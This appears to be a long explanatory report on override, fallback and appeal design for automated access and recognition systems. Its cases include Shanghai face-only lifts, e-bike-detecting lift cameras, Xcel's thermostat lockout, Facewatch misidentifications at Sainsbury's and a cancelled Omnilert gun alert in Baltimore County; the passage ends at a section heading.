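Each lock must also be set up to either open or stay locked in a power cut. A fail-safe lock needs power to stay locked, so it opens when the power fails. A fail-secure lock needs power to unlock, so it keeps people out, although the inside handle should still work. Stair doors in a tall building usually need to fail safe, because people who meet smoke on the stairs must be able to get back onto a floor. The front door of a flat can fail secure if the tenant has a metal key. Batteries keep the locks working for some hours. The log needs a battery too, or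 it will have a gap when people are most likely to dispute what happened.

If the network fails but the power stays on, many door readers keep working from a local copy of the permission list. Existing tenants can still get in, but so can a contractor whose badge the office cancelled an hour earlier, and a tenant who moved in that morning is locked out. The record should show that the reader was offline and how old its list was.

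### Shanghai lifts that took only faces

Chen (2023) reported in the Xinmin Evening News on a housing estate in Shanghai's Fengxian district whose lifts used face recognition without a fallback. The estate has 2,882 homes in towers of 21 or 29 storeys. Since about 2020, residents had been able to open the tower doors with either a face or a card. On 13 February 2023, the lifts began to accept only faces, and each resident's face would take the lift only to that resident's own floor.

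People who had not registered in time could enter the building but could not get upstairs. One resident from above the tenth floor came home from work that evening, could not start the lift and called the police. The officers fetched a guard, who showed his own face to the camera. According to the resident, the police said there had been many such calls that night.

A patient who had just come home after an operation could not get upstairs and slumped to the floor. Neighbours couldn't help, because the lift's face recognition would have taken them only to their own floors. A woman on the ground floor could not visit her granddaughter on the twentieth. Guards, cleaners and management staff could use their faces to reach every floor of every tower, so residents called those faces a master key.

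Chen reports no errors in the face matching. The problem was that somebody had set the system up so that only a registered face could start a lift. The estate already had cards as a fallback but had chosen not to accept them in the lifts.

Using a guard's face worked as an override, but a poor one. It took a police visit each time, and it probably made the record inaccurate. If the lifts kept a log, it would show a guard riding to the twelfth floor when a resident had gone home. A guard who went up there to steal something would leave the same entry.

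The management had a reason for tighter control. The estate stands on commercial land and 70% to 80% of its households rent, so many people come and go, and Chen describes frequent security problems. Most residents supported the new lifts in principle, but the estate had no residents' or owners' committee that could have raised the problem in advance, because it stands on commercial land.

The management then posted extra guards at the lifts from 16:00 to 20:00 to start a lift for anyone the camera did not accept. It also promised that guards would meet rescue crews at the gate, planned to register the faces of regular couriers, and considered issuing lift cards. The guards were an adequate fallback for people who worked office hours. A card would have been better for somebody discharged from hospital at noon, who would still have had to find a guard.

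### What Chinese rules say about another way in

China already had a rule against this when the lifts changed. Since August 2021, a Supreme People's Court provision has required courts to support residents who object when a property manager makes face recognition the only way to enter or leave the area it manages, and who ask for a reasonable alternative. It is less clear whether this covers a lift inside the building.

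Tianjin No. 1 Intermediate People's Court's *顾城、兰州城关物业服务集团有限公司等民事二审民事判决书* (2022) applied the rule to the entrance of an apartment block. A resident had let the property company collect his face data when he moved in, then objected several times that there was no other way in. The company replied that the owners' committee had approved the system and that it helped to control the pandemic. The lower court accepted the pandemic argument and rejected all his claims. The appeal court reversed this and ordered the company's local branch to delete his face data and give him another way in within five days, and to pay 6,200 yuan towards his lawyer's fees.

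The appeal alone took 100 days, from 7 February to 18 May 2022. The resident could still use the door during that time because the system had his face data, but the people in the Shanghai lobby needed a lift immediately.

The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for the Security Management of Facial Recognition Technology Applications* (2025) then set national rules, which took effect on 1 June 2025. Article 10 prohibits using face recognition as the sole means of verifying identity if another method can achieve the same purpose. People who do not consent to it must be given "other reasonable, convenient, and fast alternatives". Other national regulations can make exceptions.

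The Shanghai lifts would probably have conflicted with the aim of article 10, since a card can also show that somebody lives in a building. But the measures define identity verification as a one-to-one comparison, separately from a search of many faces. A passenger who shows only a face doesn't claim an identity, so the lift presumably searches all the registered residents, which article 10 would not cover if read literally. A regulator may well read the article more broadly, because a literal reading would exclude many of the doors where people have no choice.

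The article also leaves a practical gap, because an operator could issue cards only to the people who object to face recognition. A resident who agreed to it and came home with a bandaged face would then have no card. To cover this case, the operator has to offer the second credential to everybody.

Other parts of the measures might have prevented the problem in Shanghai. Operators must assess the effects on individuals before they start, which should have led them to ask what unregistered residents would do. They may not coerce people into face verification on the grounds that it improves service, and a lift that won't move without a face scan puts heavy pressure on people to register. Anyone can complain to the authorities, who must act promptly and report the outcome. But the article on complaints sets no deadline in days, so residents still need a guard or a card that can get them into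 the lift immediately.

### Lifts that stop for e-bikes

An override at a lift that accepts only face recognition has little downside for the operator. Lifts that won't move with an e-bike inside are a harder case, because a battery fire in a closed cabin can kill everyone in it. Qingdao Evening News (2024) describes a 2019 test in which flames came out of an e-bike's battery box within 30 seconds and quickly spread to the whole bike. Smoke from such a fire can rise through a building at up to three metres a second. In May 2021 an e-bike exploded in a lift in Chengdu and injured four adults and a five-month-old baby.

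Many Chinese buildings have since fitted cameras that recognise e-bikes. Xinmin Weekly (2022) describes a Shanghai estate where the lift doors stay open and the floor buttons stop working until the resident wheels the bike out. The open doors prevent anyone from being trapped with the battery. If people stay in the lift for more than 90 seconds, the system plays a voice prompt to check whether the lift is still running and alerts the maintenance staff.

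The Nanjinger's *Are E-Bike Fires in Homes a thing of the Past* reports such systems in 52,000 lifts in Nantong, where tampering with the camera also shuts down the lift. Nantong Fire and Rescue Detachment's *行政执法事项目录（2026年版）* (2026) publicly reproduces the rule the cameras enforce, the city's ban on e-bikes and their batteries in passenger lifts.

The cameras may also stop a lift for pushchairs and wheelchairs, which have wheels and metal frames too, but nobody seems to have published a measured rate of false stops. SHINE's *Detection system keeps e-bikes out of elevators*, a short news item on an estate that used video and a weight sensor, states that pushchairs and wheelchairs "are not affected", but gives no test results. *Research on Alarm Device to Prevent Electric Scooter from Entering Elevator Car* (Lü, Liang and colleagues, 2024) presents a similar device, and its summary reports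 no rate of false stops. *Improved Chunked Image Annotation Method for Electric Bikes in Complex Elevator Scenarios* (2026) still describes considerable challenges in detecting e-bikes in lifts.

There is at least a target. China Elevator Association's *The application of artificial intelligence technology in elevators, escalators and moving walks* (2026), a standard in force since July 2026, requires a precision of at least 95% for e-bikes, where

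precision = correct stops / (correct stops + false stops)

It also requires the system to catch at least 95% of e-bikes. At the minimum precision, one stop in 20 is false, but precision is a poor measure of how often a given passenger will face a false stop. Suppose a lift makes 15,000 trips a month and stops wrongly on one in 10,000, or 1.5 times a month. If residents also bring in 30 e-bikes a month and the camera catches them all, precision is 30 / 31.5, or 95%. If residents learn not to try, and bring in only three, precision falls to 3 / 4.5, or 67%, although the camera works as well as before. If every false stop affects the same wheelchair user, who makes 120 trips a month, the lift will stop wrongly on about one in 80 of that person's trips.

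The acceptance test in the standard cannot detect this problem. A tester pushes or rides an e-bike into the lift 20 times, from different angles. Every trial involves an e-bike, so no stop can be false, and a camera that stopped the lift for every passenger would score 100%. Adding 20 trials with pushchairs, wheelchairs and ordinary bicycles would take an afternoon, though measuring a rate as low as one in 10,000 would require many more trials.

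A false stop also does more harm to a wheelchair user, who can't take the stairs, than to someone with an e-bike, who can park it downstairs and take the next lift. The new systems partly address this. A tender that Shanghai Government Procurement published in August 2026, for 464 lifts in addition to 772 existing installations, requires a large AI model to check each detection a second time to avoid false alarms. Building managers may also choose to have e-bikes detected without blocking the lift. But after a fault the contractor's engineer has up to 12 hours to arrive, so staff on site need their own way to release the lift.

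That override should correct a mistaken detection and leave the ban in place. A guard or remote operator who sees a wheelchair in the camera image can release the lift for that trip, but has no authority to release it for an e-bike. The evidence will usually exist, because the standard requires each alarm record to include the time, a picture, and video from ten seconds before and after. Staff should add who released the lift and why, and somebody should check a sample of the images, because a guard could otherwise let a friend's e-bike through and record it as a wheelchair.

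A lift should respond differently to a camera fault than to an e-bike. Under the standard, a fault in the monitoring system must not interfere with the lift's normal operation. If the report from Nantong is accurate, anyone there could put a lift out of service by covering the camera lens. Keeping the lift running and sending somebody to clean the camera would be safer for residents who depend on the lift, although an e-bike could get in until the camera is cleaned.

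### Thermostats locked in a grid emergency

On 30 August 2022, with temperatures in Colorado above 90°F (32°C), about 22,000 customers of the utility Xcel Energy could not change their thermostats for several hours. Denver7's *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'* quotes one of them, Tony Talarico, whose thermostat was stuck at 78 or 79°F (about 26°C). Some customers reported on social media that their homes had reached 88°F (31°C). Xcel had deliberately locked the thermostats through ordinary remote control after an unexpected outage in Pueblo coincided with heavy use of air conditioning.

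The company replied, "It's a voluntary program". Customers had agreed to give up some control in return for $100 for joining and $25 a year. An Xcel executive called the lock "a bit uncomfortable for a short period of time" but very helpful to everyone. That argument is reasonable as far as it goes, because if demand exceeds supply, a utility may have to cut off whole neighbourhoods, including people who never joined any programme. CU Denver's *When the Power Goes Out, Time Runs Out* reports that roughly 1% of Americans use electricity-dependent medical equipment, which would lose power in a blackout but not when a thermostat is locked.

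It is less certain that customers had agreed to this. According to Colorado Public Radio (2022), Xcel had adjusted thermostats 35 times in six years and offered an override each time, so customers had learned that they could always refuse. Boston 25 News (2022) reports that the programme had an exception for rare system emergencies, but Talarico did not know about it. An undated enrolment page on Greater Grid still tells customers of the same programme that they can "opt out of any event, any time". A page by Google, which makes one of the thermostats, warns that Xcel may call a "critical" event if the grid needs it. Someone who joined after reading only the enrolment page could fairly say that they had not agreed to a lock.

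Utilities have milder options. In British Columbia, the terms of a similar programme from Google let customers override any adjustment by turning the dial, though they may lose their reward if they do. On a hot day in August 2025, Xcel Energy (2025) asked Colorado customers to set their thermostats to 78°F or higher, which is about where Talarico's had been locked. Both approaches leave the decision with the household, but the utility can't be sure how many households will comply. That uncertainty may not matter when the utility has hours of warning, but it does when a power station has just failed.

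### When to refuse an override, and what to offer instead

Whether to grant an override depends on how likely it is to be a mistake and on what each kind of mistake would cost. Let *q* be the probability that the person should not have the override, *A* the harm from wrongly granting it, and *R* the harm from wrongly refusing it. Granting it does less expected harm if

*q* × *A* < (1 − *q*) × *R*

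If a wrong admission would be 50 times as harmful as a wrong refusal, staff should open the door only when they are more than about 98% sure. On a freezing night the two harms may be equal, so being more than 50% sure is enough. Desk staff can't measure these quantities, but the inequality shows what they can change. Checking an identity document lowers *q*, the probability that the caller shouldn't be admitted, when the caller is honest. Limiting access to one door and one evening lowers *A*, the harm of a wrong admission. A warm lobby lowers *R*, the harm of a wrong refusal, which makes it easier to refuse someone fairly while a colleague checks their story.

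For an e-bike in a lift, *A* includes the lives of other passengers and *R* is a walk to the parking area, so staff should refuse. The rider needs a safe place to leave and charge the bike. The Shanghai estate in SHINE's report upgraded the charging points in its e-bike parking area. Without similar facilities, people will keep looking for ways to get their batteries upstairs.

A grid emergency is different because overrides do significant harm only when thousands of households use them at once, so a utility can allow some exemptions. If the 22,000 households each saved about the same amount of power, exempting the 1,100 most vulnerable would have reduced the saving by 5%. Xcel could have let people register for an exemption in advance if, for example, somebody at home had an illness that heat makes worse. Thermostats could also have unlocked automatically above a set room temperature, which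 would have protected people in the hottest homes even if they hadn't registered.

Everyone else should know before they join that the company can lock their thermostat, and for how long at most. During the event, the message on the device should give an end time and a number to call, and the people who answer need the authority to unlock the thermostat in a single home. Xcel paid customers $25 a year whether or not it locked their thermostats. Companies should pay extra for each locked hour, which would compensate the people who sat in the heat and give the company a reason to keep the lock short.

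## Appeals and human review

Opening the door for someone who was wrongly banned lets them in once, but they will be stopped again on the next visit unless a human reviews the ban and lifts it. Several British shoppers had difficulty getting such a review in 2025 and 2026. The best-documented case began at a Sainsbury's supermarket in south London.

### An ejection in Elephant and Castle

Sainsbury's uses a system from Facewatch. Cameras compare shoppers' faces with a watchlist of people whom participating shops have accused of theft, violence or other bad behaviour. If the system finds a match, it alerts store managers, who are supposed to check the match before anyone acts.

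1. On 27 January 2026, the system flagged a listed person who was in the Elephant and Castle shop, according to The Independent's *Sainsbury’s shopper felt like a ‘criminal’ after facial recognition error*.
2. Three members of staff approached a different customer, Warren Rajah, who is 42 and works with data. One of them looked back and forth between him and her phone, then nodded to her colleagues, as he told Pavlyuk, in *Sainsbury's ejects man misidentified as offender*.
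3. They took his shopping and escorted him out. When he asked why, they pointed to a poster about facial recognition in the window and told him to contact Facewatch.
4. Rajah sent Facewatch a subject access request, the legal procedure for finding out what data an organisation holds about you. Facewatch required a photograph and a copy of his passport.
5. Facewatch replied that it had no incidents or alerts associated with him and "did not play any part" in staff approaching him. It sent him back to Sainsbury's.
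6. Sainsbury's apologised and offered him a £75 voucher.

The two firms agree about what went wrong. Sainsbury's described it as "a case of the wrong person being approached in store", and Facewatch blamed human error by the shop's staff. Sainsbury's also told Pavlyuk that the technology had never misidentified anyone and that this was the first time a store manager had approached the wrong person.

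If that account is right, the system's output was correct, the watchlist needed no correction, and Rajah's dispute was with how staff acted on the output. He needed a record of their decision that showed which alert they were responding to, whom they compared with the photograph, and who decided to remove him. None of the published accounts mentions such a record, and staff gave him only the poster.

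A subject access request was a poor way for Rajah to get an explanation, because it covers data about the person who asks and the alert was about somebody else. Facewatch could truthfully tell him that it had found nothing about him in its database, and he would still not know why he had lost his shopping. A search by shop and time would have been more useful. Facewatch or Sainsbury's could then have told him, without naming the other person, that an alert about someone else had come in just before staff approached him and that staff had picked the wrong customer.

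Rajah's absence from the watchlist also doesn't prove that the camera worked. If it had mistaken his face for a listed person's, the alert would have appeared under that person's entry, and a search of the watchlist for Rajah would still have found nothing. A reviewer has to look at the live image that triggered the alert to rule this out. Facewatch told The Independent that Rajah "had not been subject to any alerts", and the listed person was in the shop, which makes a staff error more likely. But both statements come from the firms, and no outside body seems to have checked the image.

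### Who was supposed to answer him

The poster directed Rajah to Facewatch, but by the test from the Australian submissions, his complaint should have gone first to Sainsbury's, which employed the people who removed him and had the power to put things right. Sainsbury's might also have had footage, since it says in *We must put safety first in our stores* (2026) that it was the first UK retailer to give staff body-worn cameras.

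According to SmarterArticles' blog post *Facial Recognition in Shops* (2026), Facewatch acts as the data controller, the body legally responsible for the data, for its whole network, and argues that this spares retailers a regulatory burden. Contacting Facewatch makes sense for someone who disputes a watchlist entry, but much less sense for someone whom a guard confused with another customer. A person standing outside the shop cannot tell which of these has happened.

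Facewatch has since changed its tone. In November 2026, after two more Sainsbury's customers had complained, a spokesperson called the human check an important safeguard and said that "we share responsibility for making sure it works every time". But the route for shoppers was much the same as in January. Staff directed one of the two customers, Monia Indge, to a poster with a QR code linking to Facewatch's website.

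### Other shoppers, and two kinds of mistake

Tech Times UK's *Terminal Cancer Patient Wrongly Banned From Sainsbury's Over Facial Recognition Blunder* (2026) reports that security guards escorted Indge, a 58-year-old former teacher, out while she was shopping in Bromley on 7 November, without saying what she had supposedly done. Staff told her she was banned for life. She spent several days seeking answers from Sainsbury's and a second firm, and Sainsbury's apologised for a human error after ten days.

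Danielle Horan's case was different because the camera and the staff both identified the right person. *High street chain apologises over facial recognition ban* (Saatchi and Quinn) reports that staff at a Home Bargains in Salford ordered her out in May 2025. More than a week later, another branch refused her entry while she was with her mother. Facewatch asked her for a photograph and then sent her a report stating that she had left two packs of toilet paper worth £10 in her trolley while paying for other things, but she had paid for them.

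| Shopper | What staff did | Ground of dispute | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danielle Horan, Home Bargains, May 2025 | Barred her over £10 of toilet paper | Wrong data | Ban lifted after many emails; £100 voucher |
| Byron Long, B&M, Cardiff, 2025 | Accused him of stealing £75 of goods | Wrong data | Apology; refused a £25 voucher |
| Warren Rajah, Sainsbury's, January 2026 | Removed him after an alert about someone else | Sound output wrongly acted on | Apology; £75 voucher |
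| Matt Arnold, Sainsbury's, August 2026 | Refused to serve him at a self-checkout | Sound output wrongly acted on | Apology the next day; £150 voucher |
| Oleh Sinkevych, Sainsbury's, October 2026 | Told him to leave and would not say why | Sound output wrongly acted on | Apology; declined a £150 voucher |
| Monia Indge, Sainsbury's, November 2026 | Removed her and banned her for life | Sound output wrongly acted on | Apology after ten days; £150 voucher |

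The third column relies on the firms' own explanations. In Arnold's case, Facewatch told Asian Trader that its alert was correct and that the retailer had mishandled it (*Sainsbury’s pauses Facewatch system in East Dulwich store after customer wrongly challenged*). Long's case has better evidence. According to SmarterArticles, CCTV confirmed that he had paid for his only purchase on the visit in question, a £7 packet of cat treats.

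These cases are presumably a small part of the total, since they are the ones that reached journalists. SmarterArticles lists further complaints from customers of Sports Direct, Budgens and Home Bargains. TechRadar's *‘Shaking from head to toe’* describes a woman Budgens accused of stealing "loads of meat" the week before, although she had not been to that shop for months. Horan thought her ban would have stayed in place if she had sent fewer emails.

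Sainsbury's began using facial recognition in two stores in September 2025 and had it in seven in January 2026. By the summer it was in more than 55, with another 150 planned before Christmas, according to Biometric Update's *Sainsbury’s triples Facewatch facial recognition deployment across UK stores*. The company continued the rollout after Arnold's ejection, according to Neerman's (2026) *Sainsbury’s sticks with facial recognition despite “false shoplifter” controversy*.

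Sainsbury's has a serious reason for wanting the system, but even if the cameras work as well as it reports, that doesn't justify making Indge wait ten days for an answer. In a union survey the company cites, 77% of shop workers had experienced verbal abuse and more than half had been threatened. By the company's own figures, theft, harm, aggression and antisocial behaviour fell by 46% in the two trial stores, and 92% of offenders did not return. Its statement doesn't mention any comparison with similar stores that had no cameras.

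### What the regulator found in 2023

The UK's data protection regulator had already investigated Facewatch before any of these cases. In a letter to the company's founder, the ICO (2023) agreed that preventing crime was a legitimate interest and that the law allows companies to process biometric data for it. But it had concluded in February 2022 that Facewatch failed to balance this interest against people's rights and freedoms. It listed breaches of the rules on:

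- lawfulness, fairness and transparency
- using data only for its stated purpose
- how long data is stored
- the lawful basis for processing
- sensitive data such as biometrics
- data about criminal offences, including a related condition in UK law
- the rights of children

Facewatch responded with changes it had made or promised to make, and in March 2023 the ICO decided that no regulatory action was required. The ICO recommended regular audits and reviews of the company's privacy policy and risk assessments, and warned that it would revisit the matter if people reported further incidents.

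The published copy of the letter blacks out the changes, so a shopper can't tell whether any of them concerned appeals. The list of breaches also omits the legal principle that personal data must be accurate, which is the one most relevant to Horan and Long. The letter shows that the regulator once found serious problems with how Facewatch handled data, but not whether watchlist entries were reliable then or whether the company's practices are lawful now.

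SmarterArticles summarises a 2022 complaint to the ICO, written for the privacy campaign group Big Brother Watch, that explains how false entries could arise. Shop staff could upload an incident from the previous two years on reasonable suspicion alone, without a police report, and nobody told the person. Other shops within about 8 miles in London, or 46 miles in very rural areas, then received alerts about that person. Facewatch has since changed some of its practices. But if entries still spread this way, the manager who acts on an alert may know nothing about the alleged theft beyond a photograph and a line of text.

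### How many alerts are false

In the Sainsbury's cases, the firms say the alerts were correct. But face matching also produces false alerts, and the people wrongly flagged will need a review too. Their number depends on how often the system detects listed people and how often it wrongly flags everyone else. The firms' statements on these cases include neither rate.

Figures from policing can illustrate the calculation. The UK's National Physical Laboratory tested facial recognition software from a different vendor, Corsight, for Essex Police. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* reports that, with a watchlist of 18,000 photographs, the software detected 89% of listed people and wrongly flagged about one in 5,700 others. With 1,800 photographs, it detected the same share and wrongly flagged one in 57,000.

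Suppose a shop has *N* visitors a day, of whom *L* are on the watchlist. The system detects a share *d* of the listed visitors and wrongly flags a share *f* of the others. Then

share of alerts that are false = (*N* − *L*) × *f* / [*L* × *d* + (*N* − *L*) × *f*]

With 10,000 visitors and a detection rate of about 90%, this gives:

| Watchlist | Listed visitors a day | True alerts | False alerts | Share false |
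|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18,000 photographs | 5 | 4.5 | 1.75 | 28% |
| 18,000 photographs | 1 | 0.9 | 1.75 | 66% |
| 1,800 photographs | 5 | 4.5 | 0.18 | 4% |
| 1,800 photographs | 1 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 16% |

The software is the same in every row, but two out of three people flagged in the second row are innocent. The system may therefore be least trustworthy in shops with few listed visitors, where staff also get the least practice.

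Shortening the watchlist greatly reduces false alerts, so Facewatch's practice of giving each shop only the entries from its area should help, even if sharing those entries causes other problems. An operator that keeps someone on the list for a year over a £10 theft gains a small chance of stopping that person and slightly raises the risk of a false alert for everyone else who walks in.

Detection may also be worse in practice than in a laboratory evaluation. In a University of Cambridge experiment with paid actors, Essex Police's system identified only 50.7% of the people on its watchlist. With five listed visitors and the longer watchlist, that detection rate would raise the share of alerts that are false from 28% to 41% if the false alert rate stayed the same. The false alert rate may have been lower, however, because wrong identifications were extremely rare in the experiment.

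### What "99.98% accurate" could mean

Sainsbury's and Facewatch both answer complaints by saying that the system is 99.98% accurate. A system that wrongly flags one in 5,700 innocent visitors correctly ignores 99.98% of them, so the Corsight software could also be called 99.98% accurate, even in a shop where two thirds of its alerts were false.

It isn't clear that Facewatch uses the figure in this sense, because the firms' statements don't explain what it is a percentage of. SmarterArticles describes it as an operational claim about matches that the company judges itself, after two algorithms and a human reviewer have checked them. The meaning makes an enormous difference:

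- If 99.98% of *alerts* are correct, a shop with five alerts a day will get a false one about every 1,000 days.
- If the system correctly ignores 99.98% of *innocent visitors*, a shop with 10,000 visitors will get two false alerts a day.

Arnold objected that even a tiny error rate affects many people when millions shop at Sainsbury's each week, though he put the error rate at 0.2%, which is ten times too high. He is right under the second meaning, but false alerts would be rare under the first. An operator that wants shoppers to trust the figure should publish how many alerts there were, how many were false, and who decided which ones were false.

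Neither meaning covers the errors in the table of shoppers. Even a perfect face matcher would have recognised Horan as the woman on the watchlist, and staff would still have had to find the right person in the aisles. Facewatch sent 55,462 alerts to shops in May 2026. If staff approached the wrong person after only one alert in 1,000, they would have stopped about 55 innocent people that month.

### Why a human check can fail

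Sainsbury's promised on 20 January 2026 that trained colleagues review every alert before any action. A week later, staff removed Rajah. Arnold thought the problem was that people "just listen to what the machine tells them to do". Sinkevych told the Guardian that the software led staff to stop using their own judgement. Neither man is a neutral observer, but Arnold's case supports their view. He had scanned a trolley of shopping and his loyalty card and was waiting for somebody to approve his alcohol, which, as he pointed out, shoplifters don't usually do. The staff had good evidence in front of them that the camera had not used.

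Comparing strangers' faces is also harder than most people expect. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) asked people to check lists of possible matches that software had selected from a passport database. Participants made errors on more than half of the adult faces. Passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students, although specially trained facial examiners were 20 percentage points more accurate. The task was harder than comparing two photographs because each list contained several similar faces. Still, the result suggests that the extra training Sainsbury's promised its managers in Elephant and Castle may achieve little unless somebody tests whether the managers have improved.

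Seeing the computer's answer first can bias a human reviewer. *Human-Algorithm Teaming in Face Recognition* (Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, 2020) describes an experiment in which several hundred volunteers rated how similar two faces were. Some pairs were labelled with an earlier decision that they showed the same person or different people. The labels shifted the ratings by about one step on the scale, regardless of whether the volunteers thought the label came from a computer or a human. The volunteers could still tell faces apart as well as they could without labels, but a "same person" label made them more willing to accept a match.

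In the shop with five listed visitors a day, a careful manager who dismisses 80% of the false alerts would leave 0.35 a day, or about one innocent person approached every three days. A manager who usually defers to the system and dismisses only 20% would leave 1.4 a day. In both cases, the company could truthfully say that a human reviews every alert.

Simple steps can reduce deference. The manager could judge the two photographs before seeing the similarity score, and write down one visible feature that supports the match. Before anyone approaches the customer, a second member of staff could compare them with the camera image, which shows what the flagged person is wearing that day. That comparison might well have shown that Rajah was the wrong person, because someone else in the shop had triggered the alert.

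It is better to review an alert before staff approach the person than during the approach. In a shop where many visitors are on the watchlist, most alerts will be correct, and staff who argue with an actual thief at the entrance may get hurt. According to KQED, US regulators banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition after false alerts led employees to accuse innocent customers.

### What a real review needs

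An appeal brings in a second human, who can make the same mistakes as the first. Five conditions make the second decision more likely to improve on the first.

The reviewer has to be independent of the first decision, which takes more than choosing a different employee. When Horan complained, Facewatch sent her the allegation from its own database, which repeated the shop's version of events. The ban was lifted only after she repeatedly demanded that somebody look at the evidence. Reviewers have to examine that evidence themselves instead of treating the watchlist entry as proof of the theft, and they should look at the images before they read the manager's conclusion.

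They also need the record, including evidence from outside the face-matching system. For Horan this was the till data and the CCTV footage, and for Rajah it was the alert image and a note of whom staff had approached. The shop holds nearly all of this, so it should have to show that the ban is justified. A shopper who paid in cash three weeks ago and threw away the receipt can't prove much. If the shop has deleted its evidence, it should lift the ban.

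Somebody must have the authority to change the outcome. Facewatch could delete a false entry but couldn't apologise for Sainsbury's guards, while Sainsbury's could readmit Rajah but couldn't correct an entry made by another retailer. The simplest solution is for the firm the shopper contacts first to take the case, get what it needs from the other firm, and send one answer. Retailers can write this into the contract when they buy the system.

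Reviews need a deadline because a slow review prolongs the punishment. Sainsbury's contacted Arnold a day after his ejection, so the ten days it took with Indge were avoidable. One working day seems reasonable for mistaken identity, where the reviewer only compares a few images, and perhaps a week for a disputed theft. The electrician locked out of the ninth floor would need an answer before the next shift. If the firm misses its deadline, the ban should lapse until the firm decides.

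For minor allegations, the operator could also suspend the ban as soon as the banned person appeals. Letting Horan shop for another week would have risked the loss of another £10 of toilet paper at most. But if someone is accused of punching a cashier, the shop could reasonably keep that person out until the review is finished.

Finally, the identity check should require no more data than is needed to answer the person's question. Rajah objected that he had to give a third party his passport to clear his name. Facewatch replied that the law required appropriate identity checks before it could "confirm or disclose sensitive information". This is fair, because without any check an employer could send in a job applicant's photograph and find out whether shops had accused the applicant of theft. Facewatch told The Independent that it doesn't use the data for anything else and deletes it once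 people have proved who they are.

But Facewatch could probably ask for less identification. Its database is searched by face, and entries include a name only if one is known, so the passport mainly shows that the photograph belongs to the person asking. A short live video could show that too. The person could also cover the passport number, or show the document at the shop without anyone copying it. Horan apparently had to provide only a photograph. If the dispute is about what staff did, the shop can start from the time and place of the incident without searching the watchlist.

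People also need to know that they can appeal, and a poster is a poor way to tell them. When the BBC visited five Home Bargains stores in July 2025, one had a sign hidden behind a display of plants, and another had its only sign on a sliding door that moved out of view. Only five of the 50 shoppers the BBC asked knew that the shop used Facewatch. Ian Clayton, who was ejected from a Home Bargains in February 2026, found a phone number on the poster, but when he called it he heard a recorded instruction to send an email, according to SmarterArticles. Staff could instead hand people a card with the time, the alert number and the contact details of somebody who answers.

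All this costs money, and a small shop could fairly object to that. An operator can reduce the number of appeals by keeping a shorter watchlist and checking matches more carefully before staff approach anyone. Speed will also matter more if alerts start to bring the police. SmarterArticles reports that Facewatch has been preparing a system to notify police of the most serious matches in an average of four seconds, which would leave no time for a human to check them first.

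### Do appeals make decisions seem fairer?

The experiments give mixed results on whether people accept automated decisions more readily when they can appeal, and none of them was set in a building.

Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020) tested several forms of appeal against social media moderation in *"At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants"*, an online experiment. Compared with having no appeal, none of the designs improved participants' ratings of how fair, accountable and trustworthy the decisions were, or how much control they felt they had. Many participants used their appeals to dispute the decision itself, but others objected to the purpose of moderation, the use of automation, or inconsistent enforcement. A reviewer who can only restore one post can't address those broader objections, which may explain why the appeals didn't improve the ratings.

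*Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Draws and colleagues, 2023) reports a later, more encouraging experiment, in which 267 people judged automated loan decisions. The decision process varied in whether it included explanations, human oversight and a way to contest the result. Being able to contest the decision made the procedure seem fairer, and explanations improved how people rated the information they received. There was no evidence that human oversight had an effect. It may still have one, but a shop shouldn't expect a promise that "every alert is reviewed" to reassure people as much as a working appeal would.

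In *What's the Appeal?*, Lyons, Wijenayake and colleagues (2022) asked participants to choose between review processes that differed in who carried them out, how, and how long they took. Participants preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part, and a quick result, and they rated human review with participation as the fairest. Their reasons included a better chance of winning, dignity, and having somebody fully understand their situation.

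These findings are compatible because the loan experiment treated human oversight as part of how the system made its decisions, whereas Lyons and colleagues asked about a human who listens to the person affected. Many people were involved in ejecting Rajah and Indge, but none would tell them what they had supposedly done. The moderation experiment suggests that operators may not settle disputes by offering an appeal form. Sinkevych received an apology but still complained to the ICO that the whole system was flawed.

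The three studies measured opinions, mostly about hypothetical or simulated decisions, so they can't show how often appeals correct real mistakes. A shopper who gets a sympathetic hearing may rate the process as fair even if the reviewer never looks at the till data.

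## Correcting errors and supervising the system

A reviewer can often fix a wrong entry within seconds, but only in one place. Other branches may already have copied the entry, a guard may have a screenshot of it, and another computer may have locked an account because of it. The person affected will keep running into the same error until the correction reaches all of them. In two well-documented incidents, one involving an AI camera at a school and the other ordinary personnel software, somebody spotted the mistake early but the harm continued.

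### A cancelled gun alert in Baltimore County

On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was outside Kenwood High School in Maryland with his teammates, eating crisps after football practice. Omnilert software, which searches the school's camera images for guns, raised an alert about him. Reviewers cancelled the alert within two minutes. Police still arrived 17 minutes later, pointed guns at Allen and handcuffed him.

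The times below come from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025). The Baltimore Banner's account of who received the alert and how the principal missed the cancellation is based on an investigation by Maryland's inspector general for education.

| Time | What happened | Did the cancellation follow? |
|---|---|---|
| 19:04 | Omnilert's alert goes to 15 people, five from the school system and ten from the county police | – |
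| 19:05–19:06 | Two school safety officials and a safety facilitator with the county police cancel it | Yes, by text message, but the principal doesn't notice |
| 19:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school's resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school | No |
| Soon after | The officer calls the local precinct, because it is after school hours | No |
| 19:23 | The first officer arrives, looking for "a suspicious person with a weapon" | No |

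The human check worked, and there was plenty of time for the result to reach everyone. But the principal opened the alert on a phone, followed the link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. The inspector general noted that someone zooming in like this could miss the cancellation text. The principal also tried to contact safety staff, and noticed the cancellation only after the police had said the grounds were clear.

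The alert left Omnilert's system at 19:17. Cancelling it there could not change what the principal told the resource officer or what the officer told the precinct. The inspector general warned that the school system loses control over alert notifications once the police are involved, according to WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*.

The police department already had the correction because its own facilitator had helped to cancel the alert, but the precinct that sent the officers apparently did not know. The message had also become more alarming as it was passed on. Omnilert had reported an object that might be a gun, but the officers went to look for a person with a weapon.

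School staff were unsure of the procedure too. The Baltimore Banner reports that a spokesperson first said the principal had followed protocol, then corrected the statement. Administrators are supposed to deal directly with the central security office. The school system said it had trained them before switching Omnilert on, but it gave the inspector general no attendance logs. It retrained them in November.

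### A dismissal that managers could not stop

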